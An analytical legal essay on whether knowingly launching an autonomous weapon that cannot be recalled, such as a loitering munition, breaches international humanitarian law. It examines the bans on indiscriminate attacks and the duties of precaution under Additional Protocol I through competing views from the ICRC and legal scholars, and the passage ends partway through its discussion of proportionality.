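# Whether Giving Up Control of a Weapon Is Itself a Violation of International Humanitarian Law

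## What the question asks and the law it draws on

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. Its rules on attacks address human attackers, and most date from a time when a person aimed the weapon. Some weapons now select their targets after launch, and some of these leave the user no way to direct or stop them. States, lawyers and humanitarian organisations disagree about whether a party breaks the law simply by knowingly releasing such a weapon, or only if the attack violates the ordinary rules.

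A commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect something matching a stored target description, then dives into it. Nobody can call this model back after launch. The commander expects enemy armoured vehicles to pass, but none do. After an hour the munition runs out of power and falls into an empty field without hitting anyone or anything. The disagreement is over whether the commander's side has violated IHL. If it has, the violation must lie in the launch.

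### The rules on attacks

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Many of these rules are also customary law, which binds states because states follow it in practice and accept it as law. A state that never joined the Protocol must therefore still follow much of it.

The principles that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list them among the primary obligations for anyone who develops or uses autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also underlies the ban on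 indiscriminate attacks, broadly those that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify targets, choose weapons that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

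### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, uses one that several states share. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Sensors measure heat, shape, weight, speed or a radar signal in the surroundings, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a general target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.

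This definition does not require artificial intelligence. An ordinary landmine meets it, since the soldier who buries the mine does not know who or what will set it off. So do some loitering munitions and some modes of close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that warships use against incoming missiles. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already picked does not meet the definition, however sophisticated its guidance. Anyone who argues that autonomy as such is unlawful therefore has to account for some familiar weapons. As early as 1907, states wrote rules that restricted automatic contact mines at sea without banning them outright.

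### Three ways to give up control

"Giving up control" can mean three different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

A user can give up the choice of the individual target, as every user of an autonomous weapon does by definition. The ICRC writes that these users "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where it will happen.

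A user can also give up foresight by releasing a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. Bruun and colleagues distinguish technical unpredictability, which concerns whether a system will perform as it did in testing, from user unpredictability, which concerns whether the user can foresee its likely effects in a given place and on a given mission. For example, a commander who does not know what traffic uses a road cannot foresee the effects of a weapon released above it, even if the weapon passed every test.

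Then there is the power to intervene after launch. Its absence is nothing new: no gunner has ever called back a shell.

The three can come apart, as some typical cases show.

| Weapon and use | User chooses the individual target | User can foresee and limit the effects | User can stop it after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell fired at an observed gun position | Yes | Usually | No |
| Ship's close-in gun with an operator watching | No | Usually | Yes |
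| Weapon whose software goes on learning in flight, with a working off switch | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Mine in an unfenced, unrecorded field | No | No | No |
| The commander's loitering munition | No | Depends on the facts | No |

If the inability to recall a weapon were unlawful in itself, most artillery would be unlawful, since a shell cannot be recalled after firing. A reasonable reply is that a shell lands soon after firing, on a spot that a person picked, so little remains to control. The loitering munition also cannot be recalled, but no person chooses its specific target, and it stays in the air for an hour, during which a column of tanks may leave and refugees may arrive. How much that matters depends on the place, the target profile and what the commander knew of both, all of which the test case deliberately leaves open.

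### A breach without a victim

Giving up control of a weapon is "in itself" a violation if it breaks the law even when no civilian is harmed. Whether a rule can be broken without harm depends on what the rule requires. Lawyers distinguish duties of conduct, which require a party to act in a certain way, from duties of result, which require it to bring about or prevent a certain outcome. A speed limit imposes a duty of conduct, so a driver who speeds through an empty village breaks it. A contract to deliver a parcel by Friday imposes a duty of result.

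An attacker can break the rules on proportionality and precautions without harming any civilians. Proportionality depends on the harm that "may be expected" from an attack, which the ICRC describes as a prospective assessment, and precautions depend on what was feasible at the time. An attacker who strikes expecting to kill a crowd of civilians for a trivial gain has broken the proportionality rule even if the crowd has already gone home. Civilian harm alone is also not enough to prove a breach. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts appear to agree that an unintended strike is not a violation if it resulted from a malfunction or mistake that nobody intended or foresaw and the party had taken due care, although the exact standard of care is unclear.

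The general law of state responsibility allows for this. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles under which a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not list damage as a condition. In the final commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that whether there must also be damage to another state depends on the obligation in question, and that "there is no general rule in this respect". For example, a state that fails to enact a uniform law required by a treaty is in breach, and no other state has to show a loss. Intention to harm is not a general condition either.

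The 2001 articles contain secondary rules, which govern when a state is responsible for a breach and the legal consequences. Primary rules, including those of IHL, determine what the state owed in the first place. The articles allow for a breach without harm, but only a primary rule can make it a breach to launch a munition that cannot be recalled.

The commentary discusses a parallel case, in which a state has passed a statute that conflicts with a treaty but has not yet applied it to anyone. Passing the statute already breaches some obligations, but under others there is no breach until officials apply it, especially if they could still do so lawfully. A munition in the air raises much the same problem, because it may still strike a lawful target or no target at all.

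Classifying a duty as one of conduct or result does not always settle a case either. In *Colozza*, an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial of which he had no actual notice. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as imposing a duty of result, but then examined what more Italy could have done, as one would expect under a duty of conduct.

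Attribution is easy in the test case. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the International Law Commission reads this as covering acts against orders. Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the use of artificial intelligence does not change the two conditions. It does make attribution harder to prove when an armed group launches the weapon with a foreign state's backing. Even a breach without a victim would have consequences. Zigane points out that states owe the fundamental rules of IHL to the international community as a whole, so an uninjured state may still invoke the responsibility of the state that broke them.

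All this concerns the state's responsibility. Whether the commander committed a crime is a separate question, since criminal liability attaches to a person and normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. A state can therefore be in breach because of a launch even if nobody committed a crime. Some experts cited by Bruun and colleagues warn against carrying these mental elements over from criminal law into IHL.

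### Whether a launch is an attack

The test case also raises the preliminary question of whether there was an attack at all, since the munition struck nothing. This matters because many of the rules apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary.

According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States has taken the position that merely activating a weapon system "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". They put the earliest arguable start of an attack at the point where the active weapon begins to compare sensor data with its target profile, and the latest at the point where it applies force. The commander carried out an hour-long attack if the earlier point is right, but no attack if the later one is, in which case the rules specific to attacks would not apply. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians would still apply, because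 it covers military operations generally.

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because humans must make the assessments IHL requires and can make them only before switching the weapon on. It also cites a 1996 landmine treaty, which applies several of the rules that usually govern attacks to the laying of a mine. The ICRC's wording does not fully fit the test case, because it treats each instance in which the weapon selects and engages something as an attack that began at activation, and here there was no such instance. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, the ICRC treats activation in certain conditions as an indiscriminate attack, which suggests that the launch can be enough to count as an attack.

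### Three views of the test case

On the independent-duty view, IHL requires parties to keep human control or judgement over weapons, and a party that gives it up breaches that duty whatever the weapon then does. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a post from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), states this view clearly. It argues that human control of weapons is inherent in the law governing the use of force. Whenever force is used, people must make the legal judgements in real time, and the weapon must depend on their input as they do so. The post concludes that programmers must not build weapons capable of making targeting decisions.

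On this view, the commander broke the law at launch by releasing a weapon that could have killed without further human judgement. The obvious objection is that the munition used no force, so the moment for a real-time judgement never came. To meet it, a defender of the view has to hold that the duty forbids handing over the decision, as well as striking without a human judgement. The content of the duty is also unsettled. "Meaningful human control", a standard often raised in these debates, has no agreed legal definition. The ICRC insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, but it expects them to do so in advance, for every strike the weapon could make. A commander who did that carefully would have exercised the judgement even though the weapon could no longer be recalled.

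The breach-at-launch view requires no separate duty of control. On this view, a party breaches the existing rules when it releases a weapon whose effects it cannot foresee or limit, whether or not harm follows. The ICRC reasons this way when it compares using such a weapon to "blind firing", and when it says that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles might trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. The answer to the test case then depends on facts the case left open. If the commander knew that only armoured vehicles could set off the munition and that no civilians would come near during the hour, the lack of a recall function does not make the launch unlawful under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the commander launched it above a road in use without knowing what the sensors would respond to, the launch was a breach even though the field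 happened to be empty. A commander who had a recallable munition available might also have failed to take feasible precautions.

On the compliance view, an attack is lawful if it meets the rules of IHL, whether or not a human made the judgement. Bruun and colleagues report that some states see no necessary obligation to stay in control between activation and impact, and that a handful of states and experts expect autonomous functions to improve compliance. Supporters of this view would find no breach in the lack of a recall link or in the fact that a sensor, not a person, would have picked out the vehicle. They would ask whether the launch was an attack and, if so, whether it satisfied distinction, proportionality and precautions.

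One person could hold both the compliance view and the breach-at-launch view. On both, control has no legal value apart from the other rules, and a supporter of the compliance view can agree that a reckless launch over a town is unlawful. The two views differ on how much uncertainty the rules tolerate, whether activation counts as an attack, and whether a reliable machine can substitute for a commander's own foresight. Both differ most clearly from the independent-duty view when the facts favour the commander as much as possible, as when a thoroughly tested munition, with a target profile that only a tank can match, is launched over desert with no civilians in it. That launch is still a breach on the independent-duty view, at least in its real-time form, but not on the other two.

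## The ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks

The breach-at-launch view rests mainly on Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The article has three limbs, covering:

- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective; and
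- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires.

A closing clause also requires that the attack, as a consequence, be "of a nature to strike" military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction. This phrase describes the kind of attack, whatever it happens to hit, so an attack can be indiscriminate even if the munition falls into an empty field and harms no civilian. The phrase also narrows the ban, because an attacker who fires blindly into a place with nothing civilian to hit has arguably not carried out an attack of that nature.

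The definition also binds states that are not party to the treaty. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an entry in its study of customary law, concludes that the same three-part definition applies as custom in both international and non-international conflicts. States adopted Article 51 of the treaty by 77 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because it thought the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper defence against an invader, but it later ratified the Protocol without a reservation to this provision. The ICRC found no official practice to the contrary, and it counts India and the United States, neither of which is a party, among the supporters. The American position may be less consistent, since Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* describes an apparent disconnect between the US government's views and the Defense Department's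 manual on the law of war.

In a written submission, the ICRC (2020) called these prohibitions "absolute and not subject to feasibility". A commander who breaches them therefore cannot use the lack of a better weapon as a defence. That defence may succeed under the duty to take precautions, which requires only what is feasible.

### What counts as a specific military objective

Limb (a) covers unaimed attacks, such as firing an artillery shell blindly, and limb (b) covers weapons that cannot be aimed. Both depend on the phrase "specific military objective", whose meaning determines whether a commander may let the weapon select the individual target.

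Bruun and colleagues found that 27 legal experts at a workshop in Stockholm in November 2022 disagreed about the meaning of "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. If that is right, every weapon that searches for its own target breaches Article 51(4), and giving up the choice of target is a violation in itself. This would be close to the independent-duty view, although it would follow from an existing rule on aiming. Other experts read the phrase as including a class of objectives, so that a commander could lawfully send a weapon after any enemy tank in a given area.

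Article 51(5)(a), which some critics of the wider reading cited, forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. It applies only to cities, towns, villages and similar concentrations of civilians, so it does not cover a weapon that attacks tanks in a desert. The narrow reading would also prohibit a great deal, including the automatic modes of the guns that warships have used against missiles for years. Even the ICRC, which interprets the law in this field strictly, does not adopt the narrow reading. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, which assumes that a commander can lawfully aim at a class of objects.

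### Effects that nobody can limit

Limb (c) comes closest to a rule about control because it concerns a weapon's effects after the attacker has aimed it. The ICRC, citing the 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols, reads it as including weapons whose effects the user cannot control in time or space. The standard example is a biological weapon. An attacker can aim a pathogen at a barracks, but once it is released, its effects "escape from the control of the launcher", in the words of the ICRC study, and it may infect the neighbouring town.

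This still falls short of a duty to control the weapon. The treaty wording concerns limiting effects, which a user can often do in advance by choosing the place, the time and the target profile. Limb (c) also depends on other rules for its content, since the effects must stay within the limits that IHL requires. The ICRC study concedes that this "begs the question" of what those limits are. Anyone who argues that limb (c) requires human control over each strike must therefore find a basis for that requirement elsewhere in the law.

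The biological example also fits autonomous weapons imperfectly. A loitering munition makes a small, brief explosion, but the user may not know where it will happen or whom it will harm. The ICRC treats this as a problem of effects as well as of aim. The distinction makes little practical difference for an attack under Additional Protocol I, which prohibits the attack either way. It could matter under the later treaty rules on mines, which repeat limbs (a) and (b) but omit (c).

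### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Customary law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature (Rule 71 in the ICRC's study). According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, IHL prohibits some weapons as such, including their production, transfer and stockpiling, and regulates how parties use the rest. If lack of control made a weapon unlawful as such, a state might be in breach before any commander launched it.

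The scope of Rule 71 is uncertain. The ICRC study derives it from limb (b) alone, while the ICRC's 2025 paper also applies it to weapons whose effects nobody can limit. Bruun and colleagues also note disagreement over whether the rule alone makes a weapon illegal or whether a specific treaty or customary ban is needed. Few weapons clearly fall under the rule. The 1987 commentary, as Bruun and colleagues quote it, gives bacteriological warfare and the poisoning of drinking water as examples, and adds that whether an attack is indiscriminate usually depends on how the attacker uses the weapon.

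According to the ICRC, a weapon complies with Rule 71 only if a party can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Compliance depends on whether the target profile describes only military objectives, the sensors measure accurately, the software responds reliably, and the strike lands where it should.

The Stockholm experts largely agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that targets everything that moves, would be indiscriminate by nature. They disagreed about weapons whose software goes on learning after deployment. A handful thought such a weapon unlawful however it was used, because no user could assess it after testing. A few others replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable, if reviewers tested this capability first. Several experts thought the ban on indiscriminate use was the more important constraint in any case, which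 moves the inquiry from the weapon's design to the particular launch.

### The blind-firing argument

Wood (2025) reports in the *Texas National Security Review* that one objection to autonomous weapons is that some features make them unpredictable and their use therefore inherently indiscriminate. The ICRC develops a more careful version of this objection in its October 2025 paper.

The ICRC's argument starts from the requirement that the user judge every possible strike in advance. This judgement must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for changes the user could reasonably foresee. To make it, the user must know what may trigger the weapon and what a strike would then do. A user who cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain" the weapon's effects cannot ensure that those effects stay within the limits of IHL. The ICRC equates using a weapon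 in this way with firing blind, and therefore regards it as an indiscriminate attack. If the weapon's design would put any user in that position, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC expects fairly detailed knowledge, including how the sensors work, what the target profile covers, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect them. The paper compares this with precision-guided munitions, where a commander has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser to judge how false signals or a smoke screen will affect it. Several experts in Bruun and colleagues nevertheless thought it neither legally required nor practical for users to know the programming in depth.

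In one of the ICRC's examples, a commander carries out an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could also be expected to trigger it. The attack is unlawful because the weapon's target profile does not distinguish between the two kinds of vehicle, even if the commander understands the weapon perfectly well. Some profiles distinguish military from civilian objects better than others. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine, but civilians may flee in the same kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over.

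Machine learning raises a different difficulty if the software can change its behaviour after the attack has begun. The system selecting targets may then respond differently from the one the commander assessed at launch. The ICRC is also doubtful about complex swarms, in which many weapons interact and may behave in ways that nobody programmed. At best, a commander would have probabilities for how the swarm will respond to conditions that planners anticipated. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that this would be enough to direct the swarm or limit its effects, and concludes that such weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature.

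In March 2026 the ICRC reissued the paper with an executive summary and what it calls editorial updates. The argument about blind firing and the examples of the troop carrier and machine learning are the same in substance. The summary says that opaque functioning "potentially" makes weapons indiscriminate by nature, a qualification that the main text omits in both versions. Nothing suggests a change of position, but the milder wording is easier to defend, since an opaque weapon can still behave consistently.

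Both versions call on states to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC says that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons, but that new rules would strengthen the law and make the limits clear to developers and users. Its paper is an interpretation that states may follow or reject.

### When an attack begins

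Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so whether a launch alone can breach it depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC favours the moment the weapon is activated, while the alternative is the moment it strikes.

If the attack begins at activation, the commander's knowledge and choices at that moment decide whether it is indiscriminate. A commander who launches the weapon without knowing what it will hit has already violated the ban, even if by luck no civilians are harmed. If the attack begins only when the weapon strikes, the hour it spends circling is preparation, and the commander might still learn during that time that the road below is clear.

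When an attack starts is also tied to how many attacks there are. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States has argued that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, while some experts in Stockholm insisted that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so the way attacks are counted determines how often someone has to make an assessment. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack and holds that all of them begin when the weapon is activated. Article 36, a campaign group named after the Protocol's provision on reviewing new weapons, has warned that the structure of the law will not survive unless an attack has some boundaries. Without them, a commander could describe a month of strikes across a province as one attack and assess it once.

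Activation seems the better choice for the start of an attack when a crew launches a munition towards the enemy. It would be odd to say that a battery that shelled a town had not attacked it just because every shell was a dud. The same reasoning applies to a munition that never engages a target, a case the ICRC's wording does not cover. The comparison is weaker for weapons that wait for a target. Switching on an automatic gun at the perimeter of a base, where it may stand for months without firing, seems more like posting a sentry than opening fire.

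### Loss of control without a breach

Suppose a submarine crew launches a torpedo that homes in on the acoustic signature of one class of enemy submarine and has no link back to the crew. They have not picked an individual target, do not know whether or when the torpedo will strike, and cannot stop it. But they know what can trigger it, that nothing civilian is within its range, and that its battery will run out in half an hour.

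This launch is probably lawful under Article 51(4), because the crew limited the effects before they fired and the attack is not of a nature to strike civilians. The only serious objection under the article is the narrow reading of "specific military objective", which would require the crew to have identified one particular submarine. The ICRC's blind-firing argument does not make the launch unlawful either, because the crew can predict and explain what the torpedo will do. If they fired it into a busy shipping lane with a looser profile that ferries also matched, the attack would be indiscriminate, even though the crew would have just as much control over the torpedo.

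Many of the restrictions that states and experts discuss work in this way. Bruun and colleagues report proposals to confine autonomous weapons to uncluttered areas, such as at sea or in the air, and to limit how long they loiter. These limits reduce the number of things that can go wrong without making the weapon less independent. The power to intervene also does not guarantee that a launch is lawful. If a commander launches a weapon without knowing what its sensors respond to, an off switch protects civilians only when someone notices the mistake in time to use it.

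### Reliability and the acceptable error rate

A supporter of autonomous weapons can accept that effects must be foreseeable and still reject the demand for explanation. Gunners have long relied on tables that show how widely shells scatter around the point of aim, without being able to explain why a particular shell fell to the left. If a weapon strikes only tanks in ten thousand realistic trials, its user can predict what it will do, even if nobody can explain how the software recognises a tank. The ICRC asks for understanding, prediction and explanation together because the user must be able to limit the weapon's effects, but good enough prediction would seem to meet that need.

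It is hard to know when the prediction holds. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy may look for inputs that the testers never tried. Someone who understands how a weapon recognises tanks can judge whether a new camouflage net or a different landscape will cause errors, which test results alone do not show. Reliability can therefore replace explanation where the battlefield resembles the test range and the software has not changed since the trials. A weapon that learns in flight does not meet the second condition unless the trials covered how it learns.

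Bruun and colleagues observe that IHL sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon and no minimum accuracy for recognising targets. Some states and experts have proposed that users be "reasonably certain" of the weapon's effects or have "sufficient assurance", but neither standard sets a numerical threshold.

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, argues that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the available information, not certainty. He gives the example of a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Using it seems unacceptable without precautions, but the operator can fly it at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keep it at least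 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. The operator still does not know when or where the drone will strike, but Trumbull thinks these precautions make that uncertainty much less of a legal problem.

His figures also show why an error rate cannot serve as the legal test by itself. Suppose that a force sends out enough of these drones to strike everything they identify as an armoured vehicle, and that they come across *M* armoured vehicles and *C* school buses. If the 99 per cent is the share of armoured vehicles that they recognise, the expected share of strikes that hit buses is

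0.10*C* / (0.99*M* + 0.10*C*).

| Armoured vehicles | School buses | Expected strikes on armoured vehicles | Expected strikes on buses | Share of strikes that hit buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 10 | About 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0% |

The drones are the same in every row. When a hundred buses are nearby, they are as likely to hit a bus as an armoured vehicle, and it would be hard to deny that the attack is of a nature to strike both without distinction. When there are no buses or other civilian objects that could trigger the drones, the error rate has no bearing on whether they can distinguish their targets. The law sets no numerical threshold between these cases at which an attack becomes indiscriminate.

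Of Trumbull's precautions, keeping away from the places where school buses park does more to prevent an unlawful strike than flying at night. Flying at night reduces the risk to children, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object. Even perfect recognition would not guarantee a lawful attack. In another of Trumbull's examples, a weapon searches a grid of 100 square miles for 24 hours and may find its target, a tank, in an open field or in a city street. It has identified the tank correctly in both places, but in the street the expected harm to civilians may be excessive.

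Testing also affects how a party can defend a mistaken strike. A commander who has read that the drone mistakes one bus in ten for a target can hardly excuse a strike on a bus as an unforeseen malfunction. If the commander sends the drone over a road full of buses, the test report is evidence that the attack was indiscriminate from the start.

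## The duty to take precautions

A launch that complies with the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I can still breach Article 57, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The submarine crew in the earlier example aimed their homing torpedo well enough to comply with the ban. Suppose they also had a wire-guided torpedo, which they could have steered away from a wrong target after launch. Choosing the homing torpedo instead could make the launch unlawful in a strait with some fishing boats, but it would hardly matter in empty water, where there are no civilians to protect.

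Article 57 imposes duties of care, verification, choice of weapon and cancellation. It also restates the proportionality rule and adds duties to warn civilians and to choose between possible targets. Releasing a weapon that nobody can supervise reduces the user's ability to meet each of these requirements in a different way.

### Why "feasible" decides most cases

The drafters of Article 57 had to balance military and humanitarian interests. According to a 2021 post on the ICRC's blog, that balance is most visible in the concept of feasibility. Most of the duties require only what is practicable or practically possible at the time. In *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, found that what is feasible varies with time, terrain, weather, available troops and enemy activity, among other things.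 The British military manual, which the group quotes, adds the weapons available, their accuracy, and the risk each option poses to the commander's own troops.

Suppose two commanders launched the same munition, with no recall link, over the same road. The first also had a recallable version on the truck, and nothing would have interfered with its radio signal. The second faced an enemy who was jamming the relevant frequencies and shelling every position that transmitted. Both had the same degree of control over the weapon they launched, but recall was feasible for the first commander and probably not for the second, so only the first has to justify not taking that precaution.

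According to the study group, a commander may consider the safety of their own troops when judging whether a precaution is feasible. But the extra safety gained by choosing one method over another does not count as a military advantage in the proportionality assessment, because it exists only in comparison with an attack that never took place. The second commander can therefore cite the danger of shelling to the radio link's operator as a reason for doing without the link, but cannot use it to justify more civilian deaths.

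Sources differ on whether cost affects which precautions are required. The US Defense Department's 2015 manual lists money among the relevant circumstances. The study group disagreed and held that once a force has bought and issued equipment, commanders must use it where that makes military sense and will reduce civilian harm. They may still save a scarce munition for a later attack where it is needed more.

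The study group treats precautions as the rule, which an attacker may set aside as infeasible only in exceptional cases. If a commander lacks the resources to establish that a target is a military objective, the attack must not go ahead. The American manual is more lenient in tone. It describes the standard as due regard or diligence and says that wanton disregard for civilian casualties is clearly prohibited. The study group observes that this prohibition adds little, since wanton disregard implies that the attacker took no precautions.

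### An analysis or a human analyst

The central dispute is whether a human must carry out these duties. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, goes through the article clause by clause in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that it requires an analysis before and during an attack but does not require a human to do it. He thinks weapons may in future do it as well as people or better. The ICRC insists on human judgement, partly because the article refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

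Jensen reads the same phrase as covering more than the person who fires the weapon. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland objected that the wording might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to the high command, and several other delegations raised similar concerns. The official commentary records that a very large majority nevertheless wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat led by junior officers. Jensen concludes that the duties fall on everyone who plans, approves or orders an attack, so people remain answerable when a machine selects the target.

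He supports this with a scenario from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target but cannot see it because of bad weather. Intelligence staff and a lawyer have already reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself down. The pilot never makes their own legal assessment. Modern forces routinely attack this way, so control is already spread over many people and systems.

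The F-16 scenario does not establish everything Jensen needs to show. People had examined the target and found it lawful before the aircraft took off, whereas nobody has examined the object that a munition will strike when it searches for its own target, however many officers approved the mission. Spreading human judgement along a chain of command is compatible with the ICRC's position, but Jensen also has to show that the chain may leave the last step to software.

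Tim McFarland offers a way to fill that gap in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, arguing that autonomous control is itself human control. People write the software that determines when the weapon attacks, including any procedure by which it learns. In his view, the choice is between a person deciding live and a machine executing a decision process that a person laid down earlier. McFarland accepts that the kind of decision changes, since an operator may pick out individual targets or may decide something closer to a policy and leave the software to apply it. Article 57 will sometimes permit reliance on the software and sometimes require substantial direct human involvement.

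McFarland's argument usefully corrects the idea that the weapon takes over from its user. It does not settle what Article 57 requires, because the article also concerns information. A programmer who wrote the target profile two years ago could not know that refugees would take this road today. The software follows the programmer's instructions correctly but acts on less information than a person watching the road would have. The argument therefore works best where important events that the sensors do not measure are unlikely.

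### Constant care

Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, in *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation* (2018), argue that the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) has legal force of its own and covers all military operations, whereas the rest of the article covers only attacks. The International Law Association's study group agreed. Otherwise Article 57(1) would add little, since the later paragraphs already deal with attacks in detail.

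The independent duty matters for the munition that circled for an hour and fell into an empty field, because that flight was a military operation even if it was not an attack. The commander had to consider where an unexploded warhead would come down when the battery ran out. Jenks and Liivoja argue similarly that unmanned aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when the link to the operator fails.

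A user who releases a weapon that nobody can supervise can no longer act on what they learn later. Jensen quotes an expert manual on cyber operations, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which says that constant care requires awareness of the situation throughout an operation, not just while preparing it. He answers that the system itself must be able to exercise that care. This is hard for a simple munition, since a sensor tuned to the heat of a tank engine may not detect a family walking beside the road.

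The duty of constant care does not always favour human control, however. Jenks and Liivoja suggest that if self-driving military vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely piloted ones, states that owned them would arguably have to use them. They are writing about navigation and similar functions, and do not claim that the same holds for selecting targets. But their reasoning depends on how many civilians a system endangers, so the duty could favour either keeping control or giving it up.

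### Verifying the target

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The study group reads this as requiring the fullest possible use of available intelligence and surveillance, and as a duty that continues after planning. A commander with live images from a drone can keep checking up to and during the attack. The law does not expect this of a commander who has no such images and so cannot keep checking.

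The user of a weapon that finds its own targets verifies a type of object and an area, but does not check the specific object before the weapon hits it. If the weapon also has no communications link, live images lose most of their value, because a commander who sees that an approaching vehicle is an ambulance cannot stop the attack. That commander had the means to verify each target but chose a weapon that made the information useless.

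Jensen treats a machine's ability to verify a target as a technical matter that a state must settle in the legal review before it uses a new weapon. A weapon passes the review only if it can distinguish its targets well enough. This is plausible for a warship's radar signature. The difficulty grows with the time between the human assessment and the strike. An assessment may hold all day in the open ocean but only ten minutes at a crossroads. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most states prefer to judge case by case how close the assessment must be to the use of force. It must be closer when the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present.

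### Choosing the weapon

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. This is probably the article's most important clause for an unsupervised weapon, because it applies before launch, while the commander can still choose another weapon or method.

In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC states that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that was feasible in the circumstances, including one that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a munition reacts too fast for anyone to intervene, its user cannot simply argue that intervention was impossible. The rules "may require" the user to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, or to choose an autonomous weapon that can be switched off quickly over one that cannot. The ICRC adds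 that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty.

Without this reasoning, a commander could escape a duty by choosing a weapon that made the duty impossible to perform. Comparing weapons also has support outside the ICRC. The study group found that an attacker must use a guided bomb if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian casualties, although it found no obligation to buy the most precise weapons or to use the most precise one in the arsenal every time. The group expressly applied the same reasoning to the possible future use of increasingly autonomous weapons.

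Jensen replies that the clause is neutral between technologies and adds no special limit for autonomous ones. That is correct, but it contradicts the ICRC less directly than it first appears to, because a neutral rule still requires comparing the options, and a weapon that cannot be recalled may come out worse. Jensen and the ICRC disagree about how to make the comparison. The ICRC assumes in its examples that a human able to intervene will reduce the harm. Jensen would judge by results, so if trials showed that an unsupervised munition hit fewer civilians than a supervised one, the clause would favour the unsupervised one.

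The ICRC would require the weapon that allows human intervention where that intervention makes it possible to minimise civilian harm. Because this requirement depends on reducing harm, the passage supports the breach-at-launch view. It gives little support to the independent-duty view, which holds that human judgement would be owed even if it saved nobody.

### Weighing the expected harm

A user who does not know where the weapon will strike cannot make a specific estimate of the civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. The ICRC's requirement to judge every possible strike in advance applies here too, so every possible strike must be proportionate.

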